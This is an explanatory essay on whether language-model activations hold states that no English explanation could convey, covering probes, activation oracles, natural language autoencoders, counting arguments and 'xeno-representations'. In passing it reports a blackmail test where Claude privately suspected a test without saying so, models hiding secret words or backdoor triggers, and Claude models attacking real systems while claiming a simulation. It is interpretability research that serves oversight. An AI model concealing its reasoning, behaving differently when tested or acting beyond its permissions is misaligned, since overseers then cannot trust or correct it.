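# Whether unverbalizable internal states set a limit on language-based interpretability

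## What it means to explain a model's internal states in words

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. It takes in words and puts out words, but everything in between is arithmetic on long lists of numbers, which nobody designed to mean anything to a person. Interpretability research tries to work out what these numbers represent and how they lead to the model's output. Its results have mostly been diagrams, scores and lists of examples that a specialist has to interpret. In the last few years, researchers have also had language models write the interpretation in ordinary English, and developers now use such descriptions when they check new models for safety. How much this approach can explain depends on whether a model can have internal states that no possible description in words would let a person understand.

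### Activations and the tools that read them

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from the vectors it receives and adds the result to them. Researchers call the running total at each token position the residual stream. An activation is the vector in the residual stream at one layer and one token position. In Llama-3.1-8B, the model that Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, each activation has about four thousand numbers. Researchers with access to the model can copy any activation or edit it while the model runs. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) explains that such edits temporarily change how a specific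 component responds.

The simplest tool for reading a model's internal states is the linear probe. A researcher picks a property, such as whether a statement is true, and collects activations from inputs that have the property and inputs that lack it. The researcher then fits a list of weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b is positive for activations h from the first group and negative for those from the second. If the rule also works on new activations, a weighted sum is enough to detect the property. Probes take little compute, and a weighted sum can add little that isn't already in the activations. But each probe detects only a property that someone chose in advance, and a successful probe does not show that the model uses the property.

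Sparse autoencoders are used to find meaningful combinations of neurons, the single units of a network, without anyone specifying in advance what to look for. They look at combinations because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of vectors d₁, d₂, … and rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum, h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, under a penalty that keeps almost all the weights at zero. The dictionary that Li and colleagues used has 131,000 entries for each layer, 32 times the number of dimensions. Many entries, called features, match a recognizable topic, entity or grammatical pattern. But training rewards only the rebuilding, as Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out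 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, so a person or another model has to name the features afterwards by looking at the text that activates them.

Activation oracles do away with the naming. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned language models to accept activations as part of their input and answer questions about them. The oracle is a lightly retrained copy of the model under study. Its prompt holds a row of placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as whether a passage is positive in sentiment. At an early layer the researchers add the activation v to the vector h that already stands at the placeholder, scaled to the same size:

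h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The oracle then writes an answer as any language model would. Its training set had about a million examples with known answers: questions about hidden instructions given to the model, yes-or-no classifications, and predictions of up to twenty tokens before or after the place the activations came from. Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models that withhold information. Some of these models play Taboo, giving hints toward a secret word, such as "tree", without ever saying it. The oracle named the secret word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method.

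Oracles are not trained to express doubt, so they give confident answers even when they are guessing. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes another problem, text inversion, in which an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and base its answer on that text. The answer then reveals no more than reading the transcript would. Training also requires questions whose answers researchers already know, which is a problem when the aim is to discover something nobody suspected.

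### Natural language autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a restricted code. In a natural language autoencoder, or NLA, the input is a model's activation and the code is a passage of English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic developed the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). It requires no reference descriptions, because a description counts as good if a second network can rebuild the activation from it alone.

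Both networks start as copies of the target model, the one whose activations are to be explained. The first, the activation verbalizer, is a full copy. It receives a fixed prompt asking for a description of a vector, and at one marked position the activation h, multiplied by a constant, takes the place of the usual token vector. The verbalizer then writes an explanation z of four or five short snippets, under 500 tokens in all. The second network, the activation reconstructor, is a copy cut off after the layer that h came from. It sees only z, inside another fixed prompt. A learned linear map, plus a constant, turns its activation at the last token into AR(z), its estimate of the original. Training pushes down the average squared distance between the two:

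L = E ‖h − AR(z)‖²

The average covers activations from a large body of text and the explanations that the verbalizer samples for them. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, but the verbalizer learns by reinforcement because gradients of the error cannot pass through a discrete choice of words. In the recipe for open models, the verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, and training raises the probability of the ones that gave the best reconstruction.

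Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − E ‖h − AR(z)‖² / E ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always returned h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the average squared distance of activations is 0.5 from their mean and 0.15 from their reconstructions, the FVE is 0.7. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that developers validate the NLAs they release by FVE. However, FVE compares vectors and does not measure whether the sentences are true.

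The loss does not reward readable text, and a private code could satisfy it as well as English does, so the researchers made two additions to the training to keep the text readable. The first is a warm start, which is needed because a raw copy of the model has never been given a mid-network activation in place of a word and writes nonsense about it. The researchers had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, read snippets of text broken off at random points and summarize what a language model would be "thinking about" at the break. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse, which already gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. The second addition is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty grows as the verbalizer's probabilities at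 each word move away from those it had just after the warm start. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs drifted into garbled text while the FVE kept rising.

More recent versions keep this design but give the verbalizer more input. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) give it activations from 28 layers at once and a pooled summary of earlier positions. They also add a short final phase in which a judge model rewards true claims and penalizes false ones.

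Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to explain an activation from Claude Opus 4.6 as it completed a rhyming couplet. The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," which the model completes with a line ending in "starving rabbit". They took the activation from the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. One part of the explanation describes a verse about an animal, "likely completing a joke or rhyme about a rabbit", and another gives possible endings, including "He was a hungry rabbit". The explanation also quotes a line about a white jacket that isn't in the prompt. Such inventions are common enough that the researchers look for recurring themes and put little weight on single claims.

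To test whether the rabbit was really part of the model's plan, they edited the explanation. "Rabbit" became "mouse", "habit" became "house" and "carrots" became "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, took the difference Δ between the two resulting vectors, and added it to the model's own activation at the line break:

h → h + α ‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

When the strength α was high enough, the model stopped rhyming on "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention succeeded only about half the time, and some of the verses were odd ("that of a mouse in a house of a cat"). Adding a vector made from the word "mouse" may also simply make the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment partly answers this objection. The model's instructions rewarded even numbers, but the user wanted an odd one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty"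 in the explanation, the model gave odd numbers more often, even though the edit didn't say which number to give. So at least some of the wording in these explanations is connected to what the model does next.

### The worry about unverbalizable information

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that some information in activations may be "unverbalizable", meaning "encoded in a form the model cannot introspect on or express in language". Their example is a backdoor, a hidden trigger planted in a model to switch on a particular behavior. The model may be unable to state its trigger even when techniques that examine its mechanisms can detect it. The researchers are unsure whether an NLA would find safety-relevant information encoded this way. They call the concern speculative and say it does not appear to have been a barrier in their audits so far.

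That last remark is only mildly reassuring, because an audit that relies on explanations would miss any state that never reached the text, unless another method happened to detect it. One result elsewhere in the paper is consistent with this worry. On a set of classification questions, the Opus 4.6 NLA improved only from 83 to 86 percent over its entire training. The researchers list several possible reasons, including noise, the absence of the information from the activation they chose, and the possibility that the information is hard to verbalize "even for a perfect AV" (verbalizer).

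Researchers have raised the concern that some internal states can't be put into words since they began having models write the explanations. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons of a much smaller model, GPT-2. GPT-4 looked at text on which a neuron was active and proposed a short description, which the researchers scored by how well it predicted the neuron's activity on other text. Just over a thousand explanations scored 0.8 or better, and the vast majority scored poorly. When OpenAI announced the work, it listed as a limitation that some neurons may behave in ways "impossible to describe succinctly". They might respond to many distinct concepts, or represent single concepts "that humans don't understand or have words for".

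The poor scores are weak evidence for that last possibility, because the method had more obvious faults. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) reports high error rates and little causal effect even for the explanations in which GPT-4's scores indicated the most confidence. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) surveys later work that applied the same procedure to the features of sparse autoencoders. Using these features helps with neurons that mix several concepts, but not with concepts that people lack.

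### Four senses of "unverbalizable"

The word covers at least four different situations, and the case for a limit on language looks much stronger when they run together.

A model sometimes represents something that could be put into words but leaves it out of its output. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude finds information it could use to blackmail an engineer who plans to shut it down. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a less technical account of the method, describes runs in which Claude declined to blackmail the engineer and wrote nothing to suggest it suspected a test. The NLA explanations for those runs include the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." In a separate coding test, explanations showed signs of such suspicion 16 percent of the time, though Claude never voiced it. Whether or not "suspicion" is the right word,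 the explanations readily expressed the content in English.

A state is unreportable when the model represents something it cannot state even when asked. Bazzani and Mossing looked for such cases in Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They asked it to judge the age of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written and the native language of an essay's writer, phrasing each question 32 ways. Under almost every phrasing, the model did better when it read NLA explanations of four to eight of its own activations than when it read the document itself. The activations evidently contained information that the model could not use when answering from the document, although the verbalizer is also a language model and may have inferred some of that information itself. The much more capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered far more accurately from the documents alone, so what a model can report changes with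 its ability.

Information can also be unread, meaning that it is present in the activation but the available explainers miss it. An explainer is any system that takes in activations and writes text about them. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) made Taboo models with secret words such as "leaf" and "moon", then trained a separate oracle on the activations of each. Training on a model's activations made an oracle worse at recovering that model's word. In the clearest condition, an ordinary oracle recovered the secret word 94 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for oracles trained on a model with a different word and 35 percent for those trained on the matching model. Linear probes could still find the word inside the oracle that failed to say it, because training had taught the oracle to leave out the word that was always present.

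The last possibility is that a state is inexpressible, meaning that no text of usable length would let a human understand it. The available examples are hypothetical. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) imagine a feature that responds to a promise made in bad faith, a musical cadence that prepares one chord and lands on another, a legal exception that changes how a rule should be read, a branch late in a program that overturns its result, and a picture in which the object that first catches the eye turns out to be part of the background. "Expectation violation" comes close to what these share, but the model might be tracking something more exact, for which people have no concept. They argue that, in that case, even a model that tried to report everything relevant could say only which inputs activate the feature, what it resembles and what changing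 it does. Their condition, that no adequate human concept exists, is slightly weaker than inexpressibility, because a few pages of explanation can sometimes teach a reader a new concept.

Of the four kinds of state, only the inexpressible would set a principled ceiling, a limit on explanation in language that no better explainer, training or effort could remove. A state s is inexpressible if, for every text z of usable length, a person who reads z still does not understand s. This definition does not depend on the explainer, so improving the explainers cannot change whether a state meets it. A state is unspoken if the model has not produced a good text for it in its normal output, unreportable if the model has not produced one under questioning, and unread if the explainers now in use have not produced one. A good text may still exist. It plainly does in the cases just described, and for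 the Taboo models it is a single word.

An argument from these kinds of failure to a limit on interpretability therefore needs another premise, roughly that one of these systems would have found a good text if one existed. That premise currently looks weak. Bazzani and Mossing found that after the first hundred rounds of training, their NLAs got worse at mentioning the mathematical technique behind an answer, or the period of a book, while reconstruction kept improving. They suggest that the objective displaces information that does little for reconstruction. On other tests, where nothing they tried made a difference, the information may never have been in the activation. The premise would be more plausible if explainers kept improving overall but still couldn't describe the same states.

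The backdoor example shows how easily the senses can be confused. A trigger is usually a phrase or a condition in the input, and a person who found it could describe it in a sentence. The model's inability to state the trigger makes it unreportable, and perhaps unread, but gives no reason to think that language could not express it.

### Identifying a state and explaining it

Inexpressibility is a claim about understanding, so it depends on what a text must do to count as an explanation. Identifying a state only requires picking it out from others, while explaining it requires saying what it represents and what it does. Li and colleagues describe explanation similarly, saying it should help answer questions about which information in the input a hidden state represents and how that information influences the output. Pierucci and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between designation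 and interpretation. Researchers can designate a feature by a set of coordinates or an experimental procedure, then measure it and intervene on it, even if no one can say what distinction it encodes.

Šekrst and Geld show that a sentence can locate an internal state while only appearing to explain what it does. For example, an explanation might say that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part is enough to locate the state even if the second part, about what the state is for, is false. Checking the second part takes an experiment. They describe one in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the US state that contains Dallas. When the researchers suppressed a feature they had labeled "Texas" and put one for California in its place, the model's answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento".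 That result supports a claim about what the feature contributes to the answer, which locating the feature could not do on its own.

Text can always identify an activation, so any limit on language must be a limit on what it can explain. A researcher can print an activation as a list of its four thousand numbers, and a program could rebuild the activation exactly from that list, giving a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 1. But a person who read the whole list would learn nothing about what the model represents.

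## The argument from counting and from length

Researchers usually want to describe what a group of activations has in common, such as those that lead a model to refuse a request. There are far more ways to group activations than there are activations, and Pierucci and colleagues use this fact to argue that the distinctions possible inside a model outnumber the descriptions people could ever write. If the distinctions a trained model actually uses also outnumbered those descriptions, some would have no description, and better explainers would not help.

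### More properties than descriptions

The argument starts from a very broad definition of a property. Let Z be the set of all states a model could be in at some point in its computation, such as every possible activation at one layer. A property is any subset of Z, and a state has the property if it is in the subset. For example, the activations that occur when the current word belongs to a plural noun phrase form one such subset. A subset chosen by tossing a coin for each activation also counts as a property.

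The next premise is that descriptions are finite. Pierucci and colleagues allow a description to use English, mathematics, computer code or diagrams encoded in symbols, provided it is a finite string from a fixed alphabet. In principle, one could list all such strings, with shorter ones first and those of equal length in alphabetical order. Mathematicians call a collection countable if its members can be listed like this. Each string describes at most one property, so the describable properties are countable too.

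The last premise is that Z is infinite, as it would be if each number in an activation could take any real value. By Cantor's theorem, no list can include every subset of an infinite set. Suppose we have a list of properties P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, and we pair each with a different state z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on. Let D be the set of every state zₙ that Pₙ does not contain. D differs from each Pₙ in whether it contains zₙ, so D is not on the list. It follows that some properties have no description.

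Real computers store numbers to a limited precision, so a real model has only some finite number N of possible states. These states have 2^N properties, and each property can be described by listing the states that have it, but the list can be very long. If an activation has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, N is 2^65,536, which has nearly 20,000 digits. Singling out an arbitrary property takes about N bits, one yes or no for each state, which is more than any physical medium could hold. Pierucci and colleagues therefore claim a strict gap only for the infinite idealization, and for real networks they claim a gap between compact descriptions and complete listings.

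The mathematics is correct, but nearly all the properties it counts resemble the coin-toss collection. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that most subsets of Z may be arbitrary cuts, accidental correlations or noise that the model never uses. They reserve the word "representation" for an internal structure that reliably tracks some regularity and takes part in the model's computation. They say it is an empirical question whether the representations in a trained model have descriptions. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect that any particular model represents something indescribable.

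Every representation in a trained model has a finite description, because the model is a finite file of weights plus a short program that runs it, and it computes every distinction from these. "States in which the output of this unit exceeds 0.3" is a complete description for anyone who has the file. If the model draws a distinction along one direction in a 4,096-dimensional space, the direction and a threshold describe it in 4,097 numbers, or about 65,600 bits. Pierucci and colleagues would accept a candidate representation only if researchers had a repeatable procedure for locating it and intervening on it, and a written procedure is also a finite description. The properties that their theorem puts beyond description are therefore ones that no trained model computes and no experiment of this kind could find.

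The argument from length is harder to dismiss. A description that relies on the weight file may run to billions of numbers, and there may be no shorter one. A model might draw a distinction with so many exceptions that every accurate account of it is too long to read. But counting subsets doesn't show that this happens, or how often.

### Hofweber and the reply from context

Philosophers have debated a very similar argument about properties. Hofweber (2005), in *Inexpressible Properties and Propositions*, defends the view that talk about properties only generalizes over predicates, which are phrases, such as "is a dog", used to describe a thing. This view seems to imply that every property is expressible, so inexpressible properties would refute it. The counting argument appears to show that such properties exist. English has a finite vocabulary and each predicate is a finite combination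 of words, so there are only countably many predicates. But there are uncountably many real numbers, and each one has a corresponding property of being larger than that number.

Hofweber replies that the argument relies on counting only predicates that express the same property on every occasion. "Larger than that" expresses a different property whenever "that" refers to a different number. Another of his examples is the property of tasting better than Diet Pepsi. Ancient Greek had no phrase for it, and no native speaker ever came across the drink. But with a glass of it on the table, a speaker could have expressed the property with the Greek for "tasting better than this". Hofweber calls a property loosely speaker expressible if a speaker could express it in some possible context, even if no speaker is ever in that context. The more objects there are to refer to, the more properties are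 expressible in this sense. He gives the same answer to an argument that, like the one about activations, relies on there being more sets than predicates. If sets exist, they are objects too, so a speaker could refer to them in the right context.

This reply protects a theory of properties, but it offers less to someone who has to write an explanation. Hofweber lets context supply any object, including objects nobody could point to, and an infinite collection of activations chosen by coin tosses is surely one of those. The theory is also not settled, since *Deflationary Theories of Properties and Their Ontology* (Schindler, 2021) poses a problem for its treatment of inexpressible properties.

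Researchers can easily point to a structure they have found in a model, though. They can attach the vector, or the code that locates it, and write "whatever this responds to". Hofweber considers a similar explanation of how English got a word for quarks. People may have introduced the word for the kind of thing that causes certain effects on a measuring instrument. Speakers of older languages could have said this too if they had stood in front of the instrument. A phrase like this specifies what people are talking about, but they still have to work out the physics.

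Hofweber also discusses arguments that, like Cantor's, construct a property missing from a given language. These arguments do not show that some property is inexpressible in every language, because each fixed language leaves something out that a richer language may express. For example, the instructions for building the set D are a finite description of it, written in a language that can also state what the descriptions on the list refer to. English can already state what its own predicates apply to. According to Hofweber, applying the construction to English therefore produces a familiar paradox, about whether "does not apply to itself" applies to itself, rather than an example of an inexpressible property.

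Hofweber hypothesizes that human languages differ in what they can express briefly or without help from context, but that whatever a speaker of one can express, a speaker of any other could express in the right context. This leaves open whether there are "completely alien" propositions, which no speaker of any language could express in any context. He sees little reason to believe in them. The main rival he recognizes is holism, the view that an expression's meaning depends on the whole language around it, so that two sufficiently different languages can never express the same proposition. A holist might well expect a model's internal distinctions to resist translation into English. But that expectation would come from a theory of meaning, and would be just as strong if the model had only a hundred possible states.

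### How much 500 tokens can carry

The 500-token cap on an NLA's explanations limits description much more tightly than the fact that there are only countably many possible texts. If the vocabulary has 150,000 tokens, each token carries at most log₂ 150,000 ≈ 17.2 bits, so a 500-token explanation carries at most about 8,600 bits.

The number of bits an activation requires depends on how accurately the reconstructor has to rebuild it. Information theory gives an exact answer for an idealized case, in which activations follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions) with the same variance in each of d independent directions. The minimum number of bits needed to reach a given FVE is

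R = (d/2) · log₂(1 / (1 − FVE))

With d = 4,096, an FVE of 0.8 takes about 4,755 bits and an FVE of 0.99 takes about 13,600. A text of 500 tokens could reach an FVE of at most about 0.945.

Even that score would require gibberish, because a token carries 17.2 bits only if all 150,000 tokens are equally likely at every point. Readable English is much more predictable. If it carries 5 bits per token, which is only a rough guess, 500 tokens hold 2,500 bits and the highest possible FVE falls to 0.57. Yet the NLA that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained for Gemma-3-27B, an open model whose activations have more than 4,096 numbers, reached 0.71. Either its explanations carry more than 5 bits per token, or real activations take fewer bits to describe than the formula predicts.

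The second is very likely, because the formula assumes every direction has the same variance. Suppose instead that 100 of the 4,096 directions hold 90 percent of the variance. An efficient code can then ignore the other 3,996 directions and reach an FVE of 0.8 with about 160 bits, roughly a thirtieth of the earlier figure. An FVE of 0.99 still takes about 7,300 bits, because most of the remaining variance is spread thinly over thousands of directions. If activations are like this, a short text can capture most of the variance while omitting many small details, some of which could affect what the model does.

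Real activations are also not Gaussian. In an equal-variance Gaussian with 4,096 dimensions, almost all vectors have nearly the same length. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that Gemma-3-27B occasionally produces vectors much longer than the rest. (They now rescale every activation to the same length before computing the error.) For a given pattern of variances, a Gaussian is the hardest distribution to compress under squared-distance error, so other shapes can only reduce the number of bits required.

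Developers chose the 500-token budget and could choose a larger one. At 5 bits per token, the 13,600 bits for an FVE of 0.99 would fit into about 2,700 tokens, or some 2,000 words. An exact copy of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each would take about 13,000 tokens, which is still shorter than many reports. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that explaining every token becomes impractical for transcripts of more than about ten thousand tokens. But this expense limits how many activations people can have explained, not whether any one of them can be expressed in language, and the limit would ease if computing became cheaper.

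### Ineffability as lost information

Ji, Elmoznino and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Richness and Ineffability for Phenomenally Conscious States*, apply the same kind of accounting to human experience, which people often find hard to put into words. They measure the richness of a state X by its entropy H(X), the average number of yes-or-no answers needed to determine which state it is. If Y is the report that someone gives of it, the ineffability of X is the information that the report loses:

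H(X|Y) = H(X) − I(X;Y)

I(X;Y) is the information that the state X and the report Y share. One proposed explanation for much of the loss is that brain activity in working memory tends to settle into a limited number of stable patterns, called attractors. A word can label an attractor without describing the high-dimensional activity that led to it.

On this definition, ineffability is a matter of degree, and longer reports can reduce it. As Ji and colleagues point out, a picture that is worth a thousand words isn't necessarily ineffable, because a person can say a thousand words. The same definition applies to an activation X and an explanation Y. But a printout of the activation would then have zero ineffability, because it loses no information, however little it explains to a human reader.

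Ji and colleagues notice a related defect in the formula. If Bob almost always thinks of Beethoven when Alice talks about tennis, his thoughts predict hers well, so the calculated loss is small even though he has plainly misunderstood her. For communication between people, they therefore prefer a measure based on Kolmogorov complexity, K(x|y), the length of the shortest computer program that produces the state x when given y. Turning a thought about Beethoven into one about tennis takes a long program, so the loss by this measure is large. The loss for the printout is still small, however, because a very short program can turn a list of numbers back into a vector.

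They also use this measure to prove a result linking greater cognitive differences between two people to greater ineffability. Something similar probably holds for NLAs. Because the reconstructor was adapted from the target model, it can draw on much of what that model learned when interpreting an explanation. A human reader can't, and may need a much longer text to get the same information, or may not get it at all.

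### Quoting the input

Quoting the text that produced an activation is usually a simpler way to identify it than printing its numbers. A language model of the usual kind processes text from left to right, so its weights and the text up to a given token determine the activation there. Someone who has the model can therefore run the quoted text through it and read off the activation. A 200-token prompt contains at most 3,440 bits, which is less than the idealized Gaussian vector needs for an FVE of 0.8, yet it fixes the real activation completely. The weight file is enormous, but a reader needs only one copy for all activations.

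The identification also works in the other direction, from activation to prompt. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that, under standard assumptions, two different prompts almost never lead to exactly the same activation at their last token. For any two prompts, the difference between their activations is a real-analytic function of the model's weights, which is a strong form of smoothness. The difference is nonzero for at least one setting of the weights, and a real-analytic function that isn't zero everywhere can be zero only on a set of measure zero, like a curve on a sheet of paper. Random initial weights have zero probability of being in that set, and the proof shows that training by gradient descent doesn't move them into it. In billions of comparisons on six language models, the researchers found no two prompts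 with the same activation.

Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the prompt. It tries candidates for the first token until one produces the observed activation at the first position, then keeps that token and moves on to the second. SIPIT requires the activations at every position, whereas the NLAs of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues receive only one. Recovering the whole prompt from its last activation is possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), which studies recovery from the model's last layer, likewise says that there is a single correct answer and that the difficulty is computing it efficiently.

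The theorem assumes exact real numbers, and Nikolaou and colleagues list quantization, which rounds numbers to a coarse scale, as one way to produce exceptions. With 16-bit numbers, exceptions must exist. There are more possible prompts of 3,812 tokens, from a vocabulary of 150,000, than possible activations of 4,096 numbers, so some prompts must share an activation. These collisions would matter to someone trying to recover a prompt from its activation, but not to someone who has the prompt and wants the activation.

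That reader faces other complications, but in each case a slightly longer description would still identify the activation. The same prompt can give slightly different numbers on different runs, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case in which such numerical details affected whether Claude Opus 4.6 gave an odd or an even answer. If the input included an image, the quotation would have to include the image data. If a researcher has edited an activation by hand, the reader needs to know about the edit as well as the prompt.

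Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guarded against explanations of this kind. An NLA could score very well by copying its input, so they trained on activations from contexts longer than the 500-token budget, which makes a complete copy impossible. Their NLAs still occasionally quote a sentence. A larger budget would remove one limit on the score, but it would also make copying easier, and researchers would learn nothing new from the copied text because they normally already have the prompt and the model's weights. With these they can identify every activation, but they still don't know what the model is doing.

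Any limit on explanation in language would therefore have to be a limit on what human readers can understand. The relevant texts are those a person could follow without running the model, and their length depends on which concepts the person already has. One reader may need a chapter to understand a distinction that another already has a word for.

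## The argument that models may hold concepts humans lack

People who lack a concept can usually learn it, but Pierucci and colleagues suggest that they might be unable to learn some of the concepts a language model represents. Suppose a model reliably draws a distinction that affects its output and matches no human concept. Even if researchers had every weight and activation, and the model answered their questions as accurately as it could, they might still be unable to say what the distinction was. Unlike the argument from counting, this one concerns distinctions that a trained model actually uses. If it is right, and people could not acquire the missing concepts, then language-based interpretability has a limit in principle.

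### Human concepts and the remainder

Pierucci and colleagues write M for all the distinctions that a particular model represents and uses, and H for the ones that people can adequately relate to concepts they have. Whatever is in M but not in H makes up the remainder:

X = M \ H

They call the members of X xeno-representations. So far this is only a definition, and X could be empty.

Pierucci and colleagues' argument for thinking otherwise starts with the architecture. Universal approximation theorems prove that large enough networks, including transformers, can approximate any continuous function on a suitably bounded set of inputs as closely as one likes, whether or not people can understand the function. Training then keeps whatever intermediate distinctions help with prediction. Because developers train language models mostly on human writing, Pierucci and colleagues expect H to be large,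 but they see no reason why it should be all of M. This argument shows only that X could have members, since the same theorems are compatible with a network that uses only familiar concepts.

The size of X also depends on which concepts count as available to people. A model that told viral from bacterial infections in 1850 would have used a distinction nobody could explain then, though any doctor can now. If H covers only the concepts people have today, X may well have many members, but it will lose some as people learn new concepts. A member of X would be inexpressible only if H covered every concept people could acquire. Pierucci and colleagues seem to want both readings. They present their thesis as stronger than the claim that AI will have ideas people have not yet had, but they also hope research will lead to partial translation and sometimes full understanding.

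The argument's most developed example is an imaginary feature that links bad-faith promises, deceptive cadences (the ones that land on an unexpected chord), legal exceptions and late program branches. "Expectation violation" is the obvious label, and researchers could test it on punch lines and plot twists. If the feature didn't respond to most of these, they might narrow the label to surprises that make people reinterpret something earlier, which fits the cadence and the legal exception quite well, and then test that. Each new label would still be in English. Anyone who calls the feature inexpressible is predicting that every label short enough to read will fail, even though the feature is perfectly regular. A hundred failed labels would support that prediction but wouldn't prove it, because the next one might work.

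Other examples are further from anything people say. The activations for "love" and for Gödel's second incompleteness theorem have a midpoint, as any two vectors do. Pierucci and colleagues ask whether the model does something consistent there, such as bringing self-reference into descriptions of relationships, because the midpoint alone does not interest them. They also include an imaginary "echoid", which makes distant words more likely to share a feature of spelling. They admit that people could describe the echoid completely, so it hardly belongs in X.

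### What would count as a case

A candidate xeno-representation must meet three criteria. Researchers must be able to find the same internal structure across a defined set of contexts, changing it must affect the model's computation or behavior, and available interpretation methods must give a weak or unstable account of it even though the structure itself is stable. Pierucci and colleagues report no confirmed case and call their examples hypothetical. They also discuss incidents in which Claude models attacked real computer systems while stating that they were in a simulation, but they warn against treating these as evidence of a xeno-representation.

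These criteria are easier to meet than they look. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) recall a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had tested many regions without correcting for chance. Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability has the same problem, since probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can yield plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random. Researchers looking for alien concepts risk the opposite error, which is to mistake a meaningless direction for a concept humans lack. A random direction in activation space is easy to find again, alters the output if a researcher pushes hard enough along it,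 and has no good description. Pierucci and colleagues therefore want comparisons with random directions of matched size, and a fresh set of data for the final test.

Even with these controls, the requirement about interpretation covers only the methods researchers have now. A structure that passed every test would be one that researchers could not yet interpret, but they might still be able to express it in language using methods or concepts that nobody has tried.

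### Why interpretability keeps finding familiar concepts

Researchers have found representations of refusal, sentiment, truth, places, dates and parts of speech inside language models, but very few of concepts that had no name. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to the question, attributed to Enrico Fermi, of why people see no sign of aliens in so large a universe. Their answer is that researchers mostly look for what they can already name. Linear probes need labeled examples. Other methods start from a written description of a personality trait, or from pairs of texts that differ in a property the researcher chose. Sparse autoencoders need no labels for training, but researchers usually judge the features by whether they can label them afterwards. The results are therefore not a complete list of what models represent.

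This criticism is fair, and it weakens one argument against X, that nobody has found any of its members. But it provides no evidence for X. Biased searching also doesn't explain away the successes, because a well-controlled probe for a concept the model lacked would normally fail.

There is also good reason to expect models to hold familiar concepts, because predicting what people write next requires keeping track of much of what people keep track of. This reason is not conclusive, because human writing contains patterns that its writers never noticed. Pierucci and colleagues imagine one that connects a type of argument with the use of pronouns, the order of clauses and the frequency of rare words. Some networks also learn from signals for which people have few words, such as the readings of an electronic nose. And when researchers reward cooperating agents only for completing a task, the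 agents' messages can drift from ordinary language, even if the agents began with English. So the share of concepts that are familiar, whatever it is in current models, could well fall as developers rely less on human text.

A fairer search would start with the model's own parts and count how many are hard to describe. The interpretability company Goodfire recently did something similar.

### Goodfire's neuron studies

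The neurons in these studies are the hidden units of a model's MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process every token position separately. OpenAI's 2023 attempt to explain the neurons of GPT-2 suggested that few could be interpreted. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that Goodfire published in October 2026, Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, puts the share of interpretable neurons it found at about 1.7 percent by its most generous measure. Cammarata now thinks that better tools and newer models make neurons look much more interpretable. A preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B counted each neuron's positive and negative sides separately and found that roughly 90 percent of these had one main job, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained.

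On this account, many neurons that seem to mix unrelated things started by detecting one thing and then came to detect related ones. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another responds to the *Titanic* and also appeared to respond to several unrelated things. It was often detecting that the next word was "boat", but the analysis tool missed this because it looked only at earlier text. Until someone checked the text that followed, that neuron would have been a plausible candidate for a concept humans lack.

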